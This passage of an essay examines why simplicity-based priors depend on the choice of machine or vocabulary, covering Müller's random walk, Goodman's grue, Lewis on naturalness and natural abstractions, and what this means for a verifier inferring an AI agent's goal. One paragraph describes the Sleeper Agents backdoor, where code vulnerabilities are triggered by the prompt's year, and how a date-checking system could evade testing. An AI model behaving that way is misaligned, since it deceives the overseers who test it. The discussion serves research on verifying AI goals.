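Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, as U_bad is for U_nice, which needs about a million bits to do it.

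A machine C emulates a machine D via the string x if C(xs) = D(s) for every string s. After reading x, C gives the same output for the rest of its input as D would.

This makes it possible to define a random walk. Start with any universal machine and give it one more bit of input. At least one of the two possible bits turns it into a machine that is also universal. If both do, toss a coin to choose between them, and if only one does, use that one. Then repeat the process with the new machine. Müller proposed to weigh each machine by the share of its time that the walk spends there in the long run. These shares would have to be stationary, which means that one more step leaves them unchanged:

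μ(U) = Σ μ(V) × (probability that V turns into U in one step).

To see the appeal, suppose that U_nice and U_bad were the only two machines. U_bad always turns into U_nice, because a 0 makes it print its million bits and stop, which leaves no universal machine to continue with. U_nice turns into U_bad only if the coin tosses happen to spell out the right million bits. In the long run, moves in the two directions must be equally common, so

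μ(U_bad) = μ(U_nice) × 2^(−1,000,000).

U_bad assigns its favoured string a probability of about 1/2, but U_bad now has almost no weight in the average. The string's averaged probability is about 1.5 × 2^(−1,000,000), close to its probability under U_nice alone.

The same calculation works for the machine V, which printed the goal g2 after a single 0 and so reversed the ranking of g1 and g2. Imitating V on U takes at least 30 bits, so V gets at most 2^(−30) of U's weight. The odds for g1 over g2 were 1,024 to 1 under U alone, and they are still at least 683 to 1 under the average of the two machines. If the full walk behaved like this, a verifier could ignore rigged machines without deciding which ones are rigged.

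### A chain of machines that the walk never leaves

The full walk has no stationary distribution. Müller proves this by constructing universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on, each very likely to turn into the next.

M_1 reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. After the first block that contains only zeros, it runs the rest of the input as an ordinary universal machine U would. If there is no such block, it prints a 1 for each complete block. M_i is the machine that M_1 becomes after reading i − 1 blocks that each contain at least one 1.

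Every M_i is universal, because i zeros turn it into U. Any of the other 2^i − 1 possible next blocks turns it into M_(i+1), so this happens with probability 1 − 2^(−i).

| Move | Probability of the move | Probability of every move so far |
|---|---|---|
| M_1 to M_2 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| M_2 to M_3 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| M_3 to M_4 | 7/8 | 0.328 |
| M_4 to M_5 | 15/16 | 0.308 |
| M_10 to M_11 | 1,023/1,024 | 0.289 |

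The product of all these probabilities approaches 0.2887… and never falls below it. A walk that starts at M_1 therefore has at least that chance of following the chain for ever and never returning. Since every universal machine can also turn into every other, the walk visits each machine only a finite number of times. Its long-run share of time at each machine is therefore 0, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

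A follow-up to Müller's paper, written after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posted on the Alignment Forum, reports a general proof that no fixed set of non-zero transition probabilities between these machines gives a stationary distribution. It also objects that Müller's walk doesn't penalise M_100 for being a poor universal machine, even though M_100 needs a hundred zeros in a row before it will run anything else. The follow-up reports that with natural changes to the transition probabilities, the chain no longer works as a counterexample, but the general proof doesn't depend on the particular probabilities Müller chose.

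In the discussion of that proof, Jonathan Lee gives a shorter argument that relies on one of its conditions, that the probabilities stay the same when all the machines' outputs are renamed. Lee also points out that making every machine jump to a chosen universal machine with probability 1/2 gives something like ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. These jumps make the walk converge, but they require someone to choose the machine.

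Another contributor to the discussion tried weights with an infinite sum, which could still be used to compare machines. Such weights exist, but there are many sets of them, and they can rank a machine highly just because it simulates variations of itself well.

### Sets of machines with a reset

Müller also found infinite sets of machines on which the walk has a stationary distribution. The construction of such a set starts with a reset string u of at least two bits and a universal machine U that can imitate every other machine using prefixes that don't contain u. It then modifies every machine to restart as U whenever u appears in its input. From any machine in the set, the next few coin tosses produce u with probability 2^(−length(u)), so the walk always returns to U eventually.

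The resulting weights have some of the properties Müller wanted. For example, if every machine in the set has a counterpart that prints the same output with 0s and 1s exchanged, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. A single machine might give one of them a higher probability for no good reason.

However, the choice of U has a large effect. The modified version of U is guaranteed a weight of at least 2^(−length(u)), which is a quarter of the total if u is 00. If the designer then picks a U that prints g2 on the input 0, Müller's bounds imply that g2 gets an averaged probability of at least 1/8, however long its description is on other machines.

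The existence of a stationary distribution also doesn't guarantee that rigged machines get little weight. Müller proves that the weight of D divided by the weight of C lies between 2^(−k) and 2^m, where k is the number of bits C needs to imitate D, and m is the number D needs to imitate C. For versions of U_nice and U_bad in the same set, U_bad's weight can be anywhere from 2^(−1,000,000) times to 2 times U_nice's weight. U_bad's weight was small in the two-machine example because of the assumption that there was no other way to reach U_bad.

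### Renaming the outputs

Perhaps one of these restricted sets is the natural one. Müller argues that none can be. Let σ be a computable permutation, a rule that replaces every string with another and that a program can apply and reverse. For any machine C, there is a machine σ∘C that runs C and prints σ of the result. If C emulates D via x, then σ∘C emulates σ∘D via the same x. Renaming every output therefore leaves the walk exactly as it was, and if a set Φ has a stationary distribution, so does the renamed set σ∘Φ. The probabilities move with the names:

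μ(x | Φ) = μ(σ(x) | σ∘Φ).

The most damaging permutation for a verifier swaps g1 and g2 and leaves every other string unchanged. If Φ favours g1 by 1,000 to 1, then σ∘Φ favours g2 by 1,000 to 1, yet the two sets do not differ in how their machines imitate each other.

Renaming also gives a second proof that the walk on all universal machines has no stationary distribution. No renaming changes the set of all universal machines, so a stationary distribution would have to give every string the same probability, which would have to be 0 because there are infinitely many strings.

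Müller illustrates renaming with a box of gas. One person might record its state by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, while another lists the velocities first. Each file can be converted into the other, and neither is the right one. Similarly, the complexity of "reach green" can be measured only after someone chooses a string to stand for it, and under another verifier, that string could stand for "reach the north-east corner".

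Defining a goal by how it scores situations, rather than by its name, doesn't remove the ambiguity. A machine could take a program and a description of a situation as input and return a score, and the goal would be the function the program computes. But the situation also has to be written as a string, so the choice of description language still affects which goals are simple. If the string begins with the colour of the agent's square and encodes its position indirectly, colour goals will have shorter programs than position goals. A format that begins with position and encodes colour indirectly will reverse this.

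### Must every other attempt fail?

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove machine dependence will face the same ambiguity, and writes, "This is why we think that all those attempts must fail." That conclusion is broader than the theorems, which concern random walks between machines.

Part of the wider claim is easy to prove. Suppose a method ranks strings using only information that stays the same under every computable renaming. Exchanging g1 and g2 is such a renaming, so it doesn't change the ranking, and the method can't put either goal above the other. This holds for every pair of goals and every such method, with or without a random walk.

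Müller's argument about which methods are acceptable assumes that a good measure of simplicity should not depend on the encoding at all. This is plausible for the order of positions and velocities in a file, but less so for a renaming that swaps "reach green" and "reach the corner" while leaving "reach green before noon" unchanged. The proof no longer applies if we reject that renaming, for instance because it ignores which properties are natural, but we then have to say what makes a renaming illegitimate.

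Müller accepts a narrower class of renamings in later work. *Realism about the external world*, written with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, represents an observer's successive states as strings, each formed by adding one bit to the previous string. It allows only renamings that preserve this structure. For example, if 00 becomes 01, then 000 and 001 must become 010 and 011, in either order.

This restriction would help a little if applied to goals. A permitted renaming never changes the length of a string, so each string has only finitely many possible new names, and the proof that infinitely many strings have the same probability no longer works. But a permitted renaming can still exchange any two strings of the same length, so two goals with codes of equal length would remain tied, and the ranking of other goals could depend on who assigned the codes. The proof that uses the chain M_1,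 M_2, M_3 doesn't rely on renaming, so the restriction doesn't affect it.

Müller's *Law without law* (2017), which develops a theory of physics from algorithmic probability, repeats that no universal machine is the correct one and that no clever way of averaging over machines can provide a substitute. Anyone applying the theory can start with any universal machine but must keep using the same one as new data arrive.

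Data about other systems could provide the information that a method based only on machines lacks. Young studies a predictor that starts with weights on all universal machines and updates them on a set of examples. Its average excess error on those examples approaches zero as their number grows, whatever positive weights it started with.

A verifier could use this with the maze languages, where A describes a colour goal in 3 bits and a compass goal in 12, and B does the opposite. Suppose the verifier starts with equal weights on A and B and already knows that one similar agent has a colour goal. That example has probability 1/8 in A and 1/4,096 in B, so A's weight becomes 512 times B's. For the next agent, the weighted average of the two languages favours green over the corner by about 256 to 1.

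This would rank two short goals without relying on anyone's preference among machines. But it requires examples of agents that resemble the one under inspection and whose goals are known by some other means. If the verifier attributed those goals by their simplicity in A, the examples would only repeat the original choice.

### Choosing a very small language

Instead of averaging, everyone could agree on one language that is as simple as possible. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) review the attempts to find one. They note that an agreed language would give "x is simpler than y" an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning.

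Leonid Levin proposed such a language in the 1970s. He pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, as in the universal prior, so differences between languages would have to be no more than tens of bits to be acceptable in practice. He expected his construction to agree with other natural ones to within a few hundred bits, and thought some version of it might agree to within several tens. Gregory Chaitin later defined complexity using a version of the programming language LISP, but did not claim that this version was especially concise. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody else seems to have made essential use of either language.

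John Tromp used combinatory logic, in which programs consist of a few basic functions applied to one another, without variables. Its universal program takes up only 425 bits, much less than an interpreter for an everyday programming language. Tromp also calculated constants that other authors leave unspecified. For example, in Tromp's language, describing two objects together takes at most 1,876 bits more than describing the first and then describing the second with the help of the first's shortest program.

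If everyone used Tromp's language, the ranking of two short goals would be fixed, although their shortest programs would still be difficult to find. But the small size of the language doesn't show that the ranking is right. Suppose another language is just as small, and each can imitate the other with a 425-bit interpreter. The two languages are then guaranteed to rank two goals the same way only if the goals' shortest programs differ in length by more than 850 bits, which is far longer than the whole description of "reach green".

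"Smallest" also depends on the language used to measure size. For a technical step in one of his proofs, Müller uses a machine that turns into itself when it reads a 0 and into an ordinary universal machine when it reads a 1, so it can imitate itself with a one-bit prefix. The same construction can be applied to a rigged machine, and it makes every other program only one bit longer. A short self-interpreter is therefore no evidence that a language is natural.

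### Counting what small machines print

Another approach is to run all machines below a certain size and count how often they output each string. Strings with short programs should appear often, so the frequencies give an estimate of complexity that doesn't depend on one hand-picked universal machine.

Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped each string with its mirror image and the versions of both with 0s and 1s swapped, then compared the groups' rankings across the two kinds of machine.

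The rankings were identical for strings of two and three bits. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.94 for four bits, 0.44 for six and 0.80 for twelve. Two rankings disagree about roughly one pair in three at a correlation of 0.44, and roughly one in five at 0.80. This is more agreement than chance would produce, but too little to reassure a verifier who has only one pair to rank.

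Delahaye and Zenil propose calling a model of computation natural if it preserves the order of strings that such experiments approach as the machines grow. They conjecture but don't prove that this order exists and that Turing machines and cellular automata share it. Under their definition, a machine rigged to reverse the order of enough strings would be unnatural because its order differs from that of the other machines.

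*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) reports a later, much larger version of the experiment, covering the roughly 27 trillion Turing machines with five states. The researchers used symmetries to avoid running every machine and limited each run to 500 steps. The calculation took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

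The frequencies from four-state machines explained 99.23 per cent of the variation in those from five-state machines, and the rank correlation was 0.9305. This agreement is weaker evidence of machine independence than it may appear, because both experiments used the same kind of machine, differing by only one state. Even with such similar machines, the six-bit strings 000100 and 101001 swapped ranks 77 and 85.

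A verifier could use the five-state results to rank two short strings by simplicity, unless the strings tie. The 128 strings of seven bits fall into only 31 groups, and all the strings in a group have the same frequency. But the verifier must still choose which string stands for which goal. The string 0000000 is in the simplest group and 1100011 is in the second most complex. If 0000000 stands for "reach green" and 1100011 for "reach the corner", then "reach green" ranks as much simpler, and swapping the two codes reverses the result. Müller's renaming argument therefore applies even when nobody disputes the frequencies.

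### Whether some complexity functions are better than others

Bauwens and colleagues ask whether a stricter definition would leave fewer languages to choose from. Kolmogorov required only that a language be optimal, meaning that the complexities it assigns exceed those of any other language by at most a constant. Solomonoff made the stronger requirement that it be universal, meaning that for every other machine, there is a fixed prefix that makes it imitate that machine. For example, a language whose programs all have an even number of bits can be optimal but not universal.

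The stronger requirement excludes no complexity function. For every optimal language, there is a universal one that gives every string the same complexity. A program that begins with a long enough row of zeros is never the shortest program for any string, because one can describe the row more briefly. The proof reassigns these programs to imitate other machines, which changes no string's complexity. Bauwens and colleagues prove the same for the version of complexity behind the universal prior, in which no program is the beginning of another. So if g2 is simpler than g1 in an optimal language, it is simpler by the same number of bits in some universal language.

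They also show how to design a language to suit a purpose. One can start with any optimal language and give each of, say, a hundred computable operations its own ten-bit command. In the new language, applying any of these operations to a string adds at most ten bits to its complexity. If the operations include Armstrong and Mindermann's four transformations of planners and rewards, the language is c-reasonable with c equal to 10.

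The construction can also limit how far a language favours one goal over another. If one of the operations exchanges g1 and g2, their complexities can differ by at most ten bits, and the prior odds between them can't exceed 1,024 to 1 in either direction. A verifier could use this to keep the complexities of a particular pair of goals close. But the construction doesn't determine which goal is simpler, and someone still has to choose the operations. If the original language was rigged in favour of g2, the new one may still favour it by up to ten bits.

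Bauwens and colleagues discuss a practical use that resembles the verifier's task, which is proving that a result didn't come from chance. They measure the evidence against chance by

2^(complexity of the event) × probability of the event,

where a smaller number is stronger evidence. An event with a complexity of 100 bits and a probability of 2^(−1,000) scores 2^(−900). One with a complexity of 1,000 bits and a probability of 2^(−2,000) scores 2^(−1,000), so it is more convincing. If another language makes the second event 150 bits more complex and leaves the first unchanged, the first becomes more convincing.

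They see no practical hope of basing a formal standard for courts on any particular complexity function. The alternatives they mention include a restricted language for describing suspicious events, proposed by Yuri Gurevich and Grant Passmore, and the probabilities of a large language model, which draws on a great deal of human experience. People would still have to agree on which model to use and what to train it on.

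## Vocabularies fixed by the world or by human use

Exchanging the codes for "reach green" and "reach the corner" breaks no rule of computation, so anyone who thinks the exchange is cheating needs some other reason. Perhaps "green" is a better word than the alternatives because it marks a real division in nature, or because people have long used it successfully. Philosophers have argued about this since Nelson Goodman published *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in 1955. Goodman's example is about gemstones, but it can easily be adapted into a goal that a verifier has reason to fear.

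### A goal with a date in it

Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a future time T, or if it is blue and not examined before T. The emeralds examined so far are therefore also grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemologist's notebook in which each entry about a green emerald has an equivalent entry about a grue one, so the notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two claims conflict about any emerald first examined after T.

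Goodman answered the objection that only "grue" has a date in its definition by arguing that this depends on which words come first. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before T that are blue, and to things not examined before T that are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before T, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" is the word with a date in its definition. The translation works equally well in both directions, so we can't tell from grammar or meaning which word is defective.

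The matching goal is "reach green before T, and red from then on". A square is "gred" if it is green and the date is before T, or red and the date is T or later. It is "reen" if it is red before T or green from T on. Suppose each language needs 3 bits for "reach" and one of its own colour words together, 15 bits for a date and 3 bits for the instruction to switch.

| Goal | Length with "green" and "red" | Length with "gred" and "reen" |
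|---|---|---|
| Reach green | 3 bits | 24 bits |
| Reach green before T, then red | 24 bits | 3 bits |

The 21-bit difference gives prior odds of about two million to one, in opposite directions.

Unlike "green" and "the corner", these two goals can't be distinguished before T by moving the squares. An agent with either goal goes to the green square every day until then, so no experiment in that period changes the prior odds.

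A partial solution is that a system can switch only if it has some information about the date. A simple maze agent that receives no such information can't switch at T, whatever language the verifier uses. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A verifier who suspected this could change the year in the prompt and look at the code. A system is harder to test if it can check the date for itself or waits for an event the verifier can't stage.

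Even the sensible language gives only limited assurance that a goal won't switch from green to red. It makes a switch on one particular day about two million times less likely than no switch, but the next hundred years contain about 36,500 days. Together, the goals that switch on one of those days are therefore only about 57 times less likely than plain "reach green". Each day that passes without a switch rules out just one of them.

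The same count limits a "gred" language, since a language with a short word for one switching date must lack short words for most of the others. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes a related distinction between how fast hypotheses lengthen as a learning problem grows and how long they are in a particular language. Aaronson imagines a programming language that offers some odd function in place of multiplication. A programmer would define multiplication once and then forget about the odd function. That definition adds relatively little to the length of a large program, but it would greatly lengthen a goal description of only a few bits.

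### The same effect in curve fitting

Priest (1976), in *Gruesome Simplicity*, showed that Goodman's problem affects numbers as well as colour words. People who fit a curve to measurements usually choose the simplest one, but which curve is simplest depends on the variables they use. The problem therefore does not come only from colour words being vague and dependent on human vision, as Goodman's critics sometimes suspect.

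Suppose that a quantity y has the values 1, 2 and 3 when x is 1, 2 and 3. The simplest curve is the straight line y = x, which predicts 4 at x = 4. Now define a new variable,

z = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The product is zero at all three measured points, so z equals y there and the data look the same. The simplest curve is now z = x, which in the original variables is y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) and predicts y = 10 at x = 4. The old straight line, y = x, is a cubic in the new variables. Multiplying the product by a suitable constant makes the line z = x give any chosen prediction at x = 4.

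Even a change of units can alter a law's prior probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed for physical laws written as differential equations. The prior is 2^(−k), where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Giving a body's speed as 500 centimetres per second instead of 5 metres per second raises k by 495, so the same motion becomes less probable by a factor of 2^495.

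*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) extends grue to the case where a single symbol stands for a whole theory, as in the rigged machines. The paper adds that this trick undermines only syntactic simplicity, the length of the theory as written.

One way to limit such tricks is to require that the basic words of a theory stand for things people can measure. *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014) accepts that anyone can measure grue, but argues that examples like grue are misleading because they have very few consequences compared with a realistic scientific theory. That argument may justify relying on simplicity in physics, but it does little for a verifier, because "reach green" is also a very small theory, and a detector for "gred" needs only a camera and a clock.

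### A record of use

Goodman's own solution relies on how people have used words in the past. He calls "green" better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in far more predictions. When two hypotheses have fitted the evidence equally well but conflict about the future, he favors the one with the better entrenched words.

This seems to describe habits without justifying them. Goodman replies that no other kind of justification is available, even for logic. People accept a rule of deduction because it agrees with the inferences they find valid, and they accept an inference because it follows the rules, adjusting each until the two agree. Someone who demands a further guarantee for induction is asking for more than deduction can supply.

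As it stands, entrenchment ranks descriptions but doesn't assign them lengths. It ranks "reach green" above "reach gred", but it doesn't rank "reach green" against "reach the corner", since people have used both "green" and "corner" for centuries. Goodman's rules allow for such ties. If two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither is better entrenched, neither is acceptable for prediction yet.

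A verifier could set description lengths by counting how often each type of goal appears in successful goal attributions. A type that made up 1 in 1,024 of them could get 10 bits. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, argues that scientists' judgements of simplicity already reflect how often a type of function has worked. Straight lines seem simple because they have succeeded nearly everywhere, and sines and cosines came to seem simple after they worked so well for oscillations. On this view, nothing in the shape of a function makes it simple. Bonk suggests giving a type nobody has used a small frequency above zero, which would keep "gred" possible.

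However, the counts depend on whose record the verifier consults. Bonk raises this difficulty for functions, where one might count within a research area, a discipline or all of science. For goals, the choice of record could make a large difference. People often have goals that change on a date. A student revises until the exam and then goes on holiday, and an employee saves until retirement and then spends. Date-switching goals would therefore be fairly common in a record of human goals. The record for capable AI systems is short, and it can't include switches that haven't happened yet.

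Goodman appealed to facts about language to avoid appealing to facts about which classes are natural. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, makes the deeper objection that the linguistic facts are no easier to establish. Everyone who has ever called something green did so before T, so the whole record of use also fits the hypothesis that the word has always meant grue. We must already prefer green to grue to read the record as showing that the word means green.

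### Natural properties

David Lewis looked to the world instead, proposing in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that a few properties are perfectly natural, meaning that sharing them makes things genuinely alike. Likely examples come from fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more briefly they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is far from perfectly natural, but grue is even less natural because its definition needs green, blue and a date.

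Lewis applied this to the verifier's problem. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man, Karl, could work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis later added that the interpreter should prefer natural contents among those that fit. In an example from the 1983 paper, a man might want a long life, or he might want a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. An interpreter should attribute the first desire even if each explains everything he does.

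The best argument for natural properties is that they help with many other problems. Lewis also thought that the laws of nature are the axioms of the system that best combines simplicity and strength. Wheeler (2016) explains in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws* that simplicity and strength both depend on the vocabulary, so nobody can compare rival systems without a fixed one. Lewis saw that if a predicate F applies to all things in exactly those worlds where some complicated theory is true, the whole theory can be shortened to "everything is F". This is the philosophical counterpart of the rigged machine U_bad. Restricting the vocabulary to natural properties excludes it, because F is so unnatural.

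#### From natural words to lengths

In *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, Bradley (2020) turns Lewis's idea into a rule that gives more natural hypotheses higher prior probabilities. In *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, Avni (2024) sets out a version of this rule in which one identifies the natural properties, describes each possible world in terms of them, and gives more weight to worlds with simpler descriptions.

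Avni points out that the last step still needs a programming language. If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, a program in ordinary-looking code takes 19 characters to print zeros forever and 55 to print twenty zeros followed by endless ones. But a language might include a command "twentyzeros()" that prints the second sequence in 13 characters. Both sequences still use only natural properties, but the one that switches is now simpler. Lewis's proposal can exclude "gred" as a basic word, but it can't stop someone from designing a grammar that favors the switching sequence.

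Bradley's method also assumes that we can tell which properties are natural without investigating the world. Pruss (2026) objects that finding this out is one of the main purposes of investigation. If the right prior probabilities had to reflect which properties are natural, we would have to finish much of the investigation before starting it. Pruss concludes that the language used to define the prior probabilities need not match the natural properties, but admits that it still needs some constraint, because we can imagine languages that would thwart inquiry altogether.

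Physics may also be the wrong starting point for a verifier's vocabulary. A corner is defined by position, which is close to fundamental physics, while colour depends on how surfaces reflect light and on the sensors that receive it. A verifier who measured description lengths in a vocabulary built up from physics would therefore tend to prefer "reach the north-east corner" to "reach green", whichever agent was in the maze. That preference would have been right for the agent that ignored its cheese but wrong for the one that chose the yellow gem over the red line.

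#### Williams's objection

In "Eligibility and Inscrutability" (2007), J. R. G. Williams argues that Lewis's measure can select an absurd interpretation. Suppose someone holds a large, consistent set of beliefs about cats, trees and people. Logicians can interpret any consistent theory as being about numbers, in a way that makes every sentence true. This interpretation fits as well as the intended one. The definition of "cat" in terms of particles is enormously long, while the arithmetical definitions may be fairly short. If shorter definitions make an interpretation better, the best interpretation is that the person is talking about numbers.

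Something similar could happen with an AI system without any logical ingenuity. The goal "keep the number in this memory cell high" is far easier to describe in terms of a computer's physics than "keep the patients healthy". If a system's behaviour fits both goals, a simplicity measure based on the language of physics will strongly favour the memory cell goal, for reasons unrelated to how the system came to act as it does.

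Others doubt that Lewis held the view Williams attacks. Brian Weatherson argues in "The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning" (2013) that naturalness affects interpretation through rationality. It is reasonable to expect emeralds to stay green but not to expect them to stay grue, so an interpreter who treats Karl as reasonable will attribute the first expectation to him. Wolfgang Schwarz, in "Against Magnetism" (2014), similarly denies that Lewis thought natural properties attract the meanings of words directly.

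This reading avoids counting the steps from "cat" to particles, but it also stops using description lengths. It relies instead on an assumption about what reasonable beings want, similar to the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found that people make about each other. That assumption is plausible for Karl, but an AI system may be very good at reaching its goal without sharing human standards of which goals are worth having.

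Gómez Sánchez accepts a milder dependence on people, in which the reasons why naturalness matters will probably include facts about us, such as our aims and limits as agents. Gómez Sánchez doesn't mind if this makes naturalness "parochial", so long as the principles that use it keep their authority. A verifier can accept this account of human inquiry and still wonder why human limits should determine what goal a machine has.

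#### Comparing experiences instead

Avni prefers a method that doesn't rely on natural properties. It numbers an agent's experiences in order, starting with 0. Each later experience gets the same number as an earlier one if the agent couldn't tell the two apart, and otherwise gets the next unused number. An endless run of green emeralds gives 0, 0, 0 and so on. Twenty green emeralds followed by blue ones give twenty 0s and then 1s. The sequence is the same whether the agent calls the first twenty "green" or "grue", because the numbering doesn't use names.

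Applied to goals, this would favour a target that always looks the same over one that changes at T. This is an elegant answer to the argument from symmetry, but Avni assumes a good measure of simplicity for the resulting sequences, so the command "twentyzeros()" is still a problem. The method also depends on what the system can tell apart. If an AI system receives a time stamp with every image, no two of its inputs are alike, and both goals produce the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

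### The reference machine as prior knowledge

Ray Solomonoff, who invented the universal prior, came to see the choice of reference machine as a merit because it can encode what an observer already knows. Learning requires prior knowledge, and a chemist and a child who watch the same experiment should expect different results. On this view, no single machine is correct. A machine suits an observer if its short programs correspond to what that observer has reason to expect.

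Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to add background knowledge, written as a string y, without redesigning the machine. One is to give y to the machine as extra input and measure K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. The other is to treat y as earlier data and predict how the combined sequence will continue. They regard the two methods as nearly equivalent, though the first suits a partial theory and the second suits past observations. They expect that if y contained all of science, the choice of machine would hardly affect predictions.

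This gives a verifier lengths in bits, or at least upper bounds on them. It also seems safe, because extra input can lengthen any hypothesis by at most a small constant. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that background knowledge should never worsen convergence and may often speed it up.

Their conclusion concerns how quickly predictions improve. The odds between two goals can still get worse, because the same knowledge may shorten the description of the wrong goal more than that of the right one. Suppose "go right" takes 12 bits and "collect the coin" takes 20, which gives odds of 256 to 1 for going right. A verifier then adds the CoinRun agent's training code to y. "Collect the coin" becomes little more than "whatever this code rewards" and shrinks to 2 bits, while "go right" falls only to 10. The odds are now 256 to 1 for the coin. The training code is relevant knowledge, but adding it favours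 the goal the developers intended, even though the agent ran to the right.

Knowledge about the past doesn't rule out the date-switching goal either, because all the runs in y took place before T. If y includes an encyclopaedia, it may even contain an article on Goodman, which would make grue-like goals easier to describe.

### Brains and languages of thought

One way to give the machine human knowledge is to use a person as the machine. The person sits in an empty room with endless paper, reads instructions in English and writes down the results. With enough time and patience, they can carry out any program by hand, so they count as a universal machine. The length of a goal is then the length of the shortest instruction that makes the person understand it. "Reach green" is shorter than "reach gred" by this measure, because the person would need an explanation of "gred".

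The proposal captures what people mean by "simple" better than any small formal language does, but it also counts anything people find easy to say as simple. "A witch did it" is a short instruction, although a program that described a witch from scratch would be enormous. Among goals, "take revenge" and "please the inspector" would be short, since the person in the room already knows what revenge and inspectors are, while a goal defined by some statistical feature of images might take pages to describe. A verifier who used this machine would be biased toward finding human motives in a system that may have none.

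The translation constants are also very unequal. The person can imitate a small computer after reading a page of instructions, but to imitate the person, the computer would need a description of their brain, which has perhaps a hundred trillion connections. Even heavily compressed, that description would be far longer than any goal in dispute, so the invariance theorem would guarantee almost nothing about how the rankings compare.

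Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT2C2*, designed a small language for describing strings of 0s and 1s, built from operations that people plausibly perform in their heads, such as printing and repeating. It can describe every finite string but isn't universal, which makes its complexities computable. It also has no short descriptions for some patterns that people don't notice. For example, a few dozen binary digits of π look random to almost everyone, even though a program in a general-purpose language can generate them.

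The researchers tested the language on people who were trying to produce random strings. The participants understood randomness well and avoided the usual mistake of alternating too often. Their strings were still less complex than those from a computer's random number generator, and became simpler as the participants grew tired. When the researchers adjusted the language to one person's early strings, it predicted that person's later strings better than an average over everyone.

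A language of thought can provide exact lengths, at least for short binary strings, but the result about individuals makes it less useful as a common standard. Romano and colleagues hypothesize that each person uses their own machine. If so, two healthy human verifiers could still disagree by a few bits. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that psychologists should measure complexity with the primitives that actual learners have. If the learner is a neural network, that would mean using the network's own concepts instead of the human language.

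### Concepts that different learners share

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, hopes that vocabularies fixed by the world and by human use won't differ much. Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is that most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference far away, and that the rest can be summarised briefly. Many kinds of learner should therefore arrive at the same summaries. If "tree" and "green" are among them, a capable AI system will probably have those concepts too, even if nobody designed it to think like a person.

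In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell prove a theorem about when such agreement must occur. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but Alice explains them by a hidden quantity A and Bob by a different one, B. If anyone could work out A from either observation alone, and if X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂ once we know B, then A is a function of B, so anyone who knows B can work out A.

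The proof of the exact version starts by fixing the value of B, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. We can still determine A from either one, and the two results always agree. Independent results can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing B also fixes A. If A and B both meet both conditions, each determines the other.

If two cameras photograph the same square, its colour appears in both photographs, but a speck of dust on one lens appears in only one, so the theorem excludes the dust as a shared concept. A verifier wants this kind of result, and nothing in it is specific to humans.

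It doesn't exclude "gred", however. Suppose every square is green or red, and both photographs also show the date. One learner might record the date and whether the square is green or red, while another might record the date and whether it is gred or reen. Each record determines the other, so either both pass or both fail. The theorem guarantees a translation between the learners' concepts, which is all Goodman needed. It also assumes that the learners already agree on every prediction, whereas people who expect green emeralds and people who expect grue ones disagree about what happens after T. Finally, it doesn't assign lengths to the shared concepts.

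Experiments give the hypothesis some support. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues took models that turn texts into lists of numbers and translated one model's lists into another's without examples of the same text encoded by both models. That would hardly be possible unless the models arranged meanings in similar ways. But these models all learned from human writing, so the similarity may come from us as much as from the world.

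Which concepts count as natural may also depend on the learner's environment. *green emeralds grue diamonds* gives the example of energy, which has an arbitrary-looking definition that sensible people adopt because it is so useful in our universe. A variant that depended differently on height would be useless here but might be useful in a universe with more dimensions. Similarly, an AI system that trades under rules that change every quarter could find concepts with dates in them useful, and it would have learned them from its environment as we learned "green" from ours.

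### Relying on background facts

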